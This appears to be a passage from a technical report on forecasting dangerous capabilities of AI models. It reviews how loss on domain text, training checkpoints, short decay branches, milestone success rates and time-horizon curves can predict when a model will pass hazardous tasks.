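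Next, the evaluator has to keep the documents out of training. A developer can block them from its own training data, but an outside evaluator usually has to rely on documents newer than the models. Dates alone are not enough, because new software projects, for example, often contain old code. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected projects created between May and November 2024 and removed near-duplicates with MinHash, which gives each document a short fingerprint based on the word sequences it contains. Documents that share most of their text have similar fingerprints, so a computer can find them without comparing every pair in full. Xuyang and colleagues also tried to exclude model-written text, which would favour the family of models that wrote it.

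Every model should get the same amount of preceding text, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. Huang and colleagues gave all models a window of 1,900 tokens. On web text, the link between loss and scores stopped getting stronger once the sample reached about 3 million characters, or roughly 75 papers of 40,000 characters each. Even a narrow field can often supply that much text.

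Finally, the evaluator measures loss on general text to work out how much of the improvement on text from the field is part of a general improvement.

### When field loss falls by 12%

Suppose a new model's loss on general text is 0.76 bits per byte, down 5% from its predecessor's 0.80. Its loss on text from the field is 0.88, down 12% from 1.00. The model seems to have improved by 7 percentage points more on the field's text than on general text, but whether this is unusual depends on how the two losses moved together in earlier models.

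| Pattern in earlier models | Expected field loss | Unexplained fall |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses fell by the same percentage | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Field loss fell by 2 bits for each bit of general loss | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Field loss fell by 3 bits for each bit of general loss | 0.88 | 0 |

In the last row, the evaluator should have expected the whole 12% from a better general model. In the middle row, the new model predicts the field's text better than its general loss implies. One likely reason is that its developer added more text from the field. To check whether the gain is specific to the hazardous topic, the evaluator can also measure loss on a harmless neighbouring subject. If that loss has fallen just as far below its own trend, the developer may have added more scientific papers in general.

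An unexplained fall of 0.04 also means little if earlier models typically lay 0.04 above or below the trend. None of these figures shows that the model is 12% more capable, or that it will soon pass a particular test. Showing either would require a separate curve relating field loss to success, fitted to models that sometimes succeed.

The evaluator should keep the original figure of 0.88 as well as the part that the trend doesn't explain. If a model has improved at everything, subtracting the trend would leave almost nothing, but the model may be just as dangerous as one that has improved only in this field.

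### Does loss on chosen text track ability?

Huang and colleagues gave the best-known early evidence that a model's loss on text from a field tracks its ability in that field. They tested 31 models on 12 benchmarks in three areas, measuring loss on recent web pages for general knowledge, GitHub code for programming and papers for mathematics. In each area, the correlation between loss and average benchmark score was about −0.95. It was much weaker when they used loss on code to predict general knowledge or loss on web pages to predict mathematics, so the match between text and ability matters.

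Three Qwen models were left out of the mathematics fit because they had probably been trained on benchmark questions. Their benchmark scores were higher than their loss on mathematics papers predicted. Comparing scores with loss can therefore help an evaluator spot an inflated score.

The models in the study could already do the tasks. Huang and colleagues warn that the linear relationship between loss and score may not hold for abilities that have yet to emerge, which are the ones that matter most here. A straight line can't describe a score that stays at zero while the loss falls.

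The line didn't fit later programming models well either. Xuyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with them and found no clear correlation. Part of the problem was that some models' scores reflected answers left blank or written in the wrong format. On one Python test, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers, but only one after brief training on answer format. With this training and a wider set of tests, the logarithm of the average score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956.

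If the logarithm of the score follows a straight line against loss, each equal drop in loss multiplies the score by the same factor, so an ordinary straight line fitted to weak models would underestimate stronger ones. However, Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing the two fits on the same models, and the fits for single tasks were clearly worse than for the average. They say the method isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a benchmark score from loss.

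Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, chose text by how closely models' loss on it tracked their benchmark performance. They measured the loss of 90 public models on pages from tens of thousands of websites, then scored each website by comparing every pair of models. If the model with the higher loss on that website also did worse on the benchmark, the score went up by the difference in their loss ranks. If that model did better, the score went down by the same amount.

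They then trained new models on text from the highest-scoring websites. At 160 million parameters, this way of choosing text beat a standard data-selection method on all eight benchmarks. In a later pre-registered test with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, it also beat the best existing filter when both selected from unfiltered web text. These results are more than a correlation, because training on the chosen text improved the scores.

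An evaluator could use the same method to choose documents on which loss correlates with performance on a harmless stand-in for the hazardous task. With 90 models and 10,000 websites, though, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.4 for at least one website. The evaluator should therefore check that the correlation holds on models not used to choose the documents.

### Predicting one loss from another

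Subtracting the general trend requires a curve that relates the two losses. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, use

L_field = K · (L_general − E_general)^κ + E_field

The two E terms are the losses that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data from the same training source. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line, as in the lower two rows of the table.

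If κ is above 1, each further equal cut in general loss lowers the field loss by a smaller amount. With K = 1 and κ = 1.5, cutting the reducible part of the general loss from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the field loss by 0.089, and cutting it again to 0.2 lowers it by 0.075. With κ = 0.5, the gains from the same two cuts grow from 0.085 to 0.101. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw shrinking gains when models trained on English web text predicted code. The gains usually grew on the correct answers to multiple-choice tests.

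They fitted these curves to 528 models trained on six datasets, and tested them on six larger models with about 20 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. They also tried to predict the loss of a large model trained on a new dataset, using only eight small models trained on that dataset and the results from an older one. The average error was 1.6% for HellaSwag, 6.4% for MMLU's science questions and 10.2% for ARC-Easy, a test of school science. Extrapolating from compute alone gave errors of 1.7%, 5.9% and 14.3%, so using the older dataset didn't always help.

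In the middle row of the worked example, the field loss was about 4% below the trend, so a 6% error in the trend would be enough to hide the gap. Long documents should give steadier losses than short answers, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues think many of their failures came from poor estimates of the E terms, which more text wouldn't fix.

The curve also depends on the models' training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one part of the training recipe at a time and compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on how one loss mapped to another, and architecture and tokenizer usually had little effect. Changing the training data moved the whole curve. Lourie and colleagues cited this evidence for the link between equal loss and equal capability.

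One comparison used two 421-million-parameter models of the same design, one trained on a version of The Pile, a mixed text collection, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The Pile model had lower average loss on five general texts (3.41 against 3.63 nats) but higher loss on benchmark answers (4.70 against 3.88 nats). Its advantage on general text came largely from one of the five texts, The Pile itself. An evaluator who uses general text as a baseline should therefore check that it doesn't resemble one model's training data much more than another's.

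Any large change in training data can cause a departure from the trend, so an evaluator can't treat every departure as a sign of danger. The trend is much easier to interpret within a ladder of models trained on fixed data.

One of the designs that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve. That fit doesn't mean the score was about to rise.

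### Weighting the tokens that matter

Routine words can dominate the average loss on a research paper, just as they can on a reference solution. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, try to solve this by giving each token a weight:

weighted loss = −(1/N) · Σ wᵢ · log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its weight, and N is the length of the text in characters. A small language model with one extra trainable layer produces the weights. The researchers alternate between fitting a curve that predicts benchmark scores from weighted loss and adjusting the weights to improve the fit. In one reasoning problem, the highest weights went to tokens that the model could predict only by following the argument.

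The study used more than 50 open models and 550 passages sampled from benchmarks, and tested the fit mainly on models larger than those used to produce it. The table converts the study's mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average over all tokens | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
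| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The weights greatly improved the forecast on MMLU and GSM8K but made it slightly worse on HellaSwag. The method also had far more adjustable parameters than the plain averages, and it used the larger models' own token losses as input rather than forecasting them from compute.

For hazardous fields, the main obstacle is that the weights are learned from known scores, which provide no information for this if every model fails the task. An evaluator could learn weights on a harmless test in a related subject and apply them to the hazardous text, but Ge and colleagues didn't test this. A simpler option is to have experts mark the technical passages before anyone scores a model, then report the loss on those passages separately.

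### Evidence from hazardous fields

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used loss on text from a hazardous field to forecast success on hazardous tasks. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that removed such text from training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. On WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model answered about half correctly. The filtered models did much worse, although their general abilities showed no decline.

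The experiment shows that exposure to a field's text affects scores on questions about the field. However, the researchers didn't relate those scores to held-out loss, so the experiment doesn't provide the curve a forecaster needs.

A high loss on text from a hazardous field is more reassuring if the model never learned the material than if later training only suppressed it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid earlier safeguards that suppressed what a trained model knew. Their own models, trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related text. But that is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, so the result doesn't rule out recovery with more data.

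The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may be more capable than its loss on text from the field suggests.

Results for genome models are less reassuring. Evo 2, developed by the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the letters of DNA instead of words. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, from the training data, and the model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained the model further on data from such viruses. Its loss then fell on related sequences that it hadn't seen. On one test of biological prediction, it scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

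The two results don't directly conflict, because further training on sequences is meant to lower the loss on sequences, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether training on prose would bring back correct answers to questions. The modest score of 0.6 also suggests that loss can recover long before a model becomes good at using what it has learned.

### From predicting text to doing the work

Research papers mostly describe procedures that worked. They contain little about failed attempts or the tacit skills people learn by practice, such as noticing that a sample looks wrong. A model could predict the text of every paper in a field well and still be unable to help a beginner whose experiment has failed.

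Long tasks also require the model to plan, use tools, read the results and change course when something goes wrong. Text about the field contains few examples of this, so two models with the same loss on it can differ greatly as agents. Loss on logs of harmless technical work would reflect more of these skills, just as adding code helped Huang and colleagues track performance on mathematics done by programming.

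A model can also achieve a low loss by memorising text. Technical writing repeats standard descriptions and often quotes earlier papers, so removing near-duplicates will leave some copied text. As with leaked reference solutions, an evaluator can detect memorisation by rewording a sample of passages and measuring the loss again, especially if they also score a model that never saw the originals.

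Underestimating a model's ability is the more dangerous error. Chat training can raise the loss on ordinary prose without removing what the model knows, so evaluators should score the base model where they can, as Huang and colleagues did. If a model scores badly, they can repeat the measurement with relevant documents in the prompt, and again after brief further training on ordinary text from the field. If either change sharply lowers the loss, the first result was too reassuring.

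## Watching answer likelihood during a single training run

Every likelihood measure described so far also works on checkpoints, so a developer can score a model during training and forecast its final performance while there may still be time to add safeguards or stop the run.

### The procedure

The evaluator fixes the test items, reference solutions, prompts and scoring code before the run starts. If any of these changed partway through, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a shift in likelihood came from the model or the test. All the checkpoints share one tokenizer, so loss per token can be compared fairly across them.

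The evaluator then scores checkpoints spaced evenly in the logarithm of training tokens. Scoring one each time the token count has grown by 25%, for example, gives about ten scores per tenfold increase. If the checkpoints were spaced evenly in tokens, half of them would come from the second half of the run, when the token count only doubles.

Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. The evaluator can average the scores of three to five checkpoints saved close together at each scoring point. A moving average over the whole run is simpler, but it lags behind a rising score.

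The usual trend is a power law in tokens D:

L(D) = E + B · D^(−β)

The evaluator extends the run's loss curve to the planned number of tokens, then converts the predicted loss into a pass rate using a loss-to-accuracy curve fitted to other models.

To set the forecast's uncertainty interval, the evaluator can backtest the trend on the run itself. Suppose the run has reached 4 trillion of a planned 10 trillion tokens, so the forecast extends to 2.5 times the current token count. The evaluator refits the trend using only data up to 0.5, 1 and 1.6 trillion tokens, forecasts 2.5 times ahead each time, and records the errors. The interval should be wider than the spread of these errors, because there are only three and the backtests share data. The errors also don't reflect the effects of changes that developers usually save for the end of a run.

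### Why a checkpoint is not a small finished model

For most of a run the learning rate is high, so each update changes the model's weights a lot, and the weights fluctuate with the most recent batches of text. When the developer lowers the learning rate at the end, these fluctuations shrink and the loss drops faster than its earlier trend.

Many developers also change the data late in training, in a stage called *midtraining*. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, then gave more weight to science, mathematics and code to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong trained small models on general web text and added five types of midtraining data at different points. The gains were specific to each field and especially strong for mathematics and code.

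Suppose that in a run of 10 trillion tokens, the task loss after D tokens is L(D) = 0.5 + 0.8 · (D/10^11)^(−0.3), and the pass rate is 1/(1 + exp(20(L − 0.6))). Suppose also that the final decay and the change of data each lower the task loss by 0.05 nats. The invented figures below are based on these assumptions.

| What the forecast includes | Task loss | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 5 trillion tokens | 0.75 | 5% |
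| Trend extended to 10 trillion | 0.70 | 12% |
| Trend and learning-rate decay | 0.65 | 27% |
| Trend, decay and new data mix | 0.60 | 50% |

An evaluator who only extended the trend would forecast 12% for a model that ends up passing half the time.

Post-training can raise the score again. The model card *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems, using the largest Delphi model. The share of correct answers rose from about 4% to about 29%. These figures are the reward on the training problems, which the model trained on 20 times, so the gain on new problems may be smaller. A forecast for the base model alone would not have predicted this gain.

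### Short decay runs

The evaluator can correct for the learning rate by copying a checkpoint and training the copy a little longer while its learning rate falls to zero. The main run continues unchanged, and the copy becomes a finished model trained on fewer tokens than the full run.

Suppose the evaluator in the example starts such branches at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens and makes each 10% longer than the run so far. The branches end at 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 trillion tokens and together use 0.7 trillion extra tokens, or 7% of the main run. The evaluator can then forecast the finished model's loss directly by extending the trend in the branches' final losses. The decay should take up about the same share of each branch as it will of the full run, because a much shorter decay may lower the loss by less.

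A second branch from the same checkpoint can use the planned late data mix, and the difference between the two branches estimates the mix's effect. Wolfe, in the newsletter *Deep (Learning) Focus*, describes a similar use of short runs, in which 1 to 10 billion tokens of further training are enough to identify helpful datasets. Without separate branches, the effect of the data mix is hard to tell apart from the effect of lowering the learning rate. In Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, for example, the team kept the learning rate high until 3.78 trillion tokens, then lowered it and added higher-quality data in the same phase.

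The evaluator can also apply the planned post-training to a finished branch. An early branch may still gain less from it than the final model will, especially if post-training can only strengthen skills the model already has.

A late jump in likelihood can also be misleading if benchmark items have leaked into the training data. During the final phase of its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin discovered that GSM8K material had leaked in through a cached collection, and switched to a cleaner mathematics mix. When likelihood jumps just after a change of data, the evaluator should check for leaked items before trusting the jump.

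### Early evidence from OPT

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It compared general loss with average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. The curves for different sizes largely overlapped, so models with the same loss had about the same accuracy regardless of size.

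Compute was a worse predictor. Among checkpoints with equal compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest. The larger models had been trained on less text by then and were probably earlier in their learning-rate schedules, so treating their checkpoints as finished models would have understated what that compute could achieve.

On six tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, accuracy rose once the loss fell below about 2.1 nats. Xia and colleagues describe the growth during training as smooth, although scores on individual tasks fluctuated a lot. In the two largest models, the gap in likelihood between right and wrong options started to widen at the same loss, so it helps explain the rise in accuracy but gave little advance warning of it.

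They also found tokens whose likelihood fell steadily in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training. In larger models, the likelihood of these tokens fell and then recovered. A trend based on a few short answers could therefore point the wrong way for part of a run.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores change between neighbouring checkpoints. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. An evaluator who compared only two checkpoints could mistake this variation for progress.

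One study defines noise as the standard deviation of the scores over the last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. To test this measure, the researchers trained 20 more models, ten with different random seeds and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). The checkpoints of a single run can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, so no extra training is needed.

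Signal is the largest score gap between any two models trained with similar compute, also divided by the mean score. The table compares the benchmarks' usual scores with bits per byte on the correct answers. The last two columns give the relative error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's results from those of much smaller models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
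|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Bits per byte had the lower forecast error on 73% of the 30 benchmarks, but results on SQuAD, a reading test, show that less noise doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The two error columns also aren't directly comparable, because one measures error in bits per byte and the other measures error in accuracy. On GSM8K, a 5.9% error in bits per byte can become a large error in accuracy where the accuracy curve is steep.

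Averaging the last checkpoints of the small models reduced the error in forecasting bits per byte on 20 of 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval. At almost any point during training, smoothed scores were also better than scores from single checkpoints at predicting which of two models would finish ahead.

Averaging scores across checkpoints doesn't remove error from the choice of questions. All the checkpoints answer the same questions, so if those questions are unusually easy, the average will be too high. If a test score is zero at every checkpoint, its relative noise is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by a mean of zero.

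### Extrapolating scores on expert solutions

Patel and colleagues also applied their 80 reference-solution scores, which ranked models from different families well in combination, to checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-3-7B. For each benchmark, they fitted

f(t) = a − b · t^(−c)

where t is training time. They chose the score that extrapolated best from the first half of the available checkpoints to the second half, then refitted it to all of them.

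Using checkpoints up to 350,000 steps, they forecast the score at about four times that compute. The average error over six hard reasoning benchmarks was 3% of the score's range over training. The error is a larger share of the change being forecast, because a power law rises mostly early in training. With c = 0.3 and a first checkpoint at 10,000 steps, only 15% of the range would come from the last quadrupling of compute, so a 3% error would be a fifth of that change.

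In a second test, the researchers predicted accuracy on ten easier multiple-choice benchmarks. They fitted curves to checkpoints up to 80,000 steps and tested them at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 points using their scores, 5.9 using general loss and 5.5 using compute.

Their scores gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a science test, they were off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exact. Each error comes from a single final checkpoint, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. The curve also appears to take the final checkpoint's reference-solution score as input, which a real forecast would have to predict too.

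The results come from one model, and Patel and colleagues didn't forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning benchmarks. They fit a separate trend to the model's post-training checkpoints, and its average error was 3.8% of the range when extrapolated to nearly twice the compute. They didn't forecast from pretraining into post-training, which is the forecast a safety evaluator would most need.

### A neural network that forecasts the rest of a run

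*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. Its inputs are the run's accuracies so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of web text. It outputs five quantiles of the accuracy at a chosen later point, which give a central forecast and an interval.

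NeuNeu was trained on 144 public runs from DataDecide, with 66 tasks each. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted accuracy over the remaining four fifths with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which use a sigmoid to map general loss to accuracy. The test runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model in the training runs had 1 billion. About 78% of the true accuracies fell inside NeuNeu's 80% interval, so the intervals were well calibrated on average.

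The comparison with NeuNeu gave the logistic laws one advantage and one disadvantage. They received the new run's true future loss, which no forecaster would have in practice, but none of its early accuracies. A general-purpose curve forecaster that was given the early accuracies performed about as well as the logistic laws, so much of NeuNeu's advantage probably comes from being trained on language-model runs.

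NeuNeu may not help when every past accuracy is at the guessing rate. A version without the token probabilities achieved about 90% of the full version's improvement over logistic laws, so most of the benefit came from the accuracies. Accuracies at the guessing rate can't show how close the model is to success. The token probabilities might, but they come from general web text and contain nothing specific to the task.

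Using probabilities instead of losses also makes early progress harder to see. When the loss on a token falls from 6 to 5 nats, its probability rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, while a fall from 1 to 0.5 nats raises it from 37% to 61%. Hu and colleagues found that probabilities worked better than losses, and suggested that small changes late in training matter more than changes while a model is near chance.

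A low average error doesn't show that the network can predict a rise from the floor either. If most scores that start at the floor stay there, the network can achieve a low average error by always predicting a flat line for them, while missing the few that rise. A direct test would use only runs whose accuracy was at chance for the first fifth and later rose. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports no such test. Its 66 tasks are all classification tasks, so it also doesn't cover open-ended tasks with a floor of zero.

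### Forecasts after the data mix changes

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* forecasts mathematics loss when Delphi models continue training on new data mixes. One approach extrapolates from the start of the midtraining run itself:

L(τ) = F + A · g(τ)

Here τ is the fraction of midtraining completed, F is the final loss, and A is the total drop in loss. The function g goes from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and the project compares four shapes for it.

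The forecast can depend heavily on which curve shape is used. Suppose the loss is 1.00 at the start, 0.92 after a tenth of midtraining and 0.87 after a fifth. An exponential curve through these points ends at 0.79, and a logarithmic one ends at 0.70, yet the two differ by only about 0.015 after two fifths of midtraining. The project shows which shape had the lowest error on completed runs, but a forecaster has to choose before the run ends, and should base that choice on smaller models that have already finished on the same mix.

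The other approach needs no data from the new run. For each combination of data mix and learning rate, the project fits a power law that predicts final mathematics loss from the base model's compute. It fits the law to base models from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and holds out those at 10^21 and 10^22 to check the predictions. Removing the largest models from the fit makes the predictions for the held-out models worse.

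The second approach gives an evaluator a forecast before the data mix changes, but the developer first has to train a series of small models of increasing size on the planned mix.

### How much of the run is left

At a fixed model size, compute grows in proportion to tokens. The table continues the 10-trillion-token example and assumes the run takes 100 days.

| Share of tokens seen | Final compute relative to compute so far | Days left | Fall in loss still to come on the trend |
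|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 99 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 10 times | 90 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 4 times | 75 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2 times | 50 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 20 | 0.01 |

A forecast made halfway through the run is fairly safe because it covers only a doubling of compute, but it gives little warning. If new safeguards take 60 days to prepare, the warning has to come by the time the model has seen 40% of its tokens, when compute will still grow by a factor of 2.5. A developer who needs to know a factor of 10 ahead would have to rely on the first tenth of the run, when likelihoods are still far from their final values and no branch has shown the effect of the late changes.

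Checkpoints are therefore most useful for updating a ladder forecast made before the run began. They can also provide direct evidence. If a branch taken 30% of the way through the run passes some of the tasks after decay and post-training, the finished model will very probably pass them too.

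## Combining step success rates into whole-task success

The methods so far forecast success on a single question or action. An agent working on a long task may need dozens of steps, and perhaps no agent has ever finished. If the evaluator can estimate the success rate of each step, the chain rule of probability combines them:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

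The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance of passing a step in runs that have passed all the earlier ones. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each step has a 35% chance of finishing a ten-step task and a 3% chance of finishing a 32-step task. To have a 50% chance of finishing the 32-step task, it would need a 97.9% chance of passing each step.

### Multiplying plain averages

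Suppose half of an agent's runs pass each of ten steps with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.5. The average success rate at each step is 74.5%, and multiplying ten of these averages gives a whole-task success rate of 5%. But the agent completes 45% of its runs, because those with the higher step success rate finish about 90% of the time.

The chain rule still gives the correct whole-task success rate if each step's rate is measured only among runs that passed every earlier step. Good runs are more common among those that have passed step 1, so the success rate at step 2 is 83%, and by step 10 it is 99%.

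Averages over questions had the same problem in the earlier test of mixed difficulty, so an evaluator with several tasks should multiply the step success rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides every step. If that factor is favourable 5% of the time, an agent passes each of two steps 5% of the time when tested on them separately. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 0.25% for completing both steps, but the actual rate is 5%.

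### Testing the milestone method

A *milestone* is an intermediate step whose completion an evaluator can check. In its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind used milestones for tasks that an agent never finished. Its researchers started the agent several times with the earlier milestones already complete, recorded how often it reached the next one, and multiplied the rates.

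Højmark and colleagues (2024) first tested this method on a simulated task with two milestones, each with a 1 in 20 chance of success, so the whole task has a 1 in 400 chance. In 100 runs of the whole task, about five get past the first milestone, and there is a 78% chance that none finishes the task. Testing each milestone 100 times took about the same compute and cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5. Adding more milestones helped less and less, and eight did nearly as well as sixteen.

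They then built ten automatically graded agent tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, and ran each milestone and each whole task 100 times. They started later milestones from states the model had reached in its own successful runs, if it had any. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Measured rate, all steps in order | Measured rate, final output only |
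|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Secret Santa | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

When a run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the estimates matched the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final output counted, seven of the ten measured rates were above the 97.5% intervals. Two of those seven were less than 2 percentage points above the upper limit, which could be chance with 100 runs, but the gaps on the scavenger hunt and freon tasks were far too large to be chance.

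The method underestimated whole-task success, which is the dangerous direction for a safety evaluator, who usually cares about the final output. Højmark and colleagues give several reasons for the error. An agent can complete some milestones in a different order, or skip one and guess its result. In one of their tasks, a step had 12 possible answers, so a guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right. An agent can also take an unplanned route, as when one model solved a problem in marathons per hour but the milestone required kilometres per hour. Models also sometimes got an intermediate result right but did not submit it.

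The method suits tasks with only one sensible route. One example is creating a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address.

The estimate also depends on the state each step starts from. On the agent-script task, the one failure under strict grading, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor. The estimate was well below the measured 1% when the second milestone started from those solutions, but 4.3% when it started from a human-written one. Evaluators who can't tell which kind of state is more realistic should test both and report the difference.

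### Expert help counted in bits

DeepMind's next method measures how much help an agent needs to pass a milestone it never passes on its own. At each step, the evaluator samples several possible actions and sorts them by the probability the model gives them. An expert picks the first one that makes progress. Choosing the option in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to assuming the model takes that step with probability 1/(i(i + 1)).

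Even the first option counts as one bit, so the formula gives the agent a 50% chance on a step that it always gets right. Twenty trivial steps add up to 20 bits, which the formula converts to a success chance of about one in a million. A single very hard step, where the expert has to go down to about the thousandth option, also counts as 20 bits. An agent could almost always finish the first task and almost never the second, so no formula can convert a bit count into a success rate.

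This happened in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues. In one task, the model only had to submit 1 and keep doubling it. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the bits implied a success rate of 0.4%, which is what eight first choices would give.

They suggest having the expert count how many of the sampled actions make progress, then choose the best one and continue. If 3 of 10 make progress, the estimated success rate for that step is 30%. This method gave an estimate of 98% on the doubling task. On the freon task it gave 24%, but the measured rate was 58%. The method assumes that the other seven actions would never lead to success, which becomes less plausible as agents get better at correcting their mistakes.

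(DeepMind's last resort, the probability of a complete human-written solution, has the problems described earlier for reference solutions.)

### Retries, and what a failure erases

Multiplying first-try success rates treats any failed step as the end of the run. If an agent passes a step 70% of the time and gets three independent tries, its success rate on that step rises to 97.3%. Over ten such steps, its chance of finishing is 76% instead of 3%. Real retries help less because an agent that has misunderstood the problem may repeat its mistake. The evaluator should therefore measure how often the agent passes a step within the time or tokens it will have.

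It also matters how much progress a failure destroys. Suppose a task has four steps, the agent passes each with probability 1%, and it can make 100 tries at single steps in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes among the 100 tries, and its chance is 1.8%. For small p, the chance of finishing k steps in B tries is roughly

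B · p^k if every failure resets the task

(Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied exact versions of these calculations to a DeepMind task with four milestones. The agent had failed all ten tries at each milestone. They calculated how many tries it could have in deployment before they could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The limit was at least 169 tries if failures reset the task (185 with a more laborious calculation), and 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

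Those limits assume that no alternative route exists and that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The experiments on alternative routes and the example with one hidden factor show how either assumption can fail.

### A half-life for agents

Evaluators often lack success rates for individual steps but know how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation, times people on a set of tasks and fits a curve relating that time to an AI agent's success rate. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

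*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that much of this data can be explained by a constant rate of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, just as doubling the number of equally hard steps would. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.

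Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for humans. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

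The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% horizon. The table shows a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column uses the kind of curve METR fits, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task length, h is the horizon, and β is 1.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
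| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

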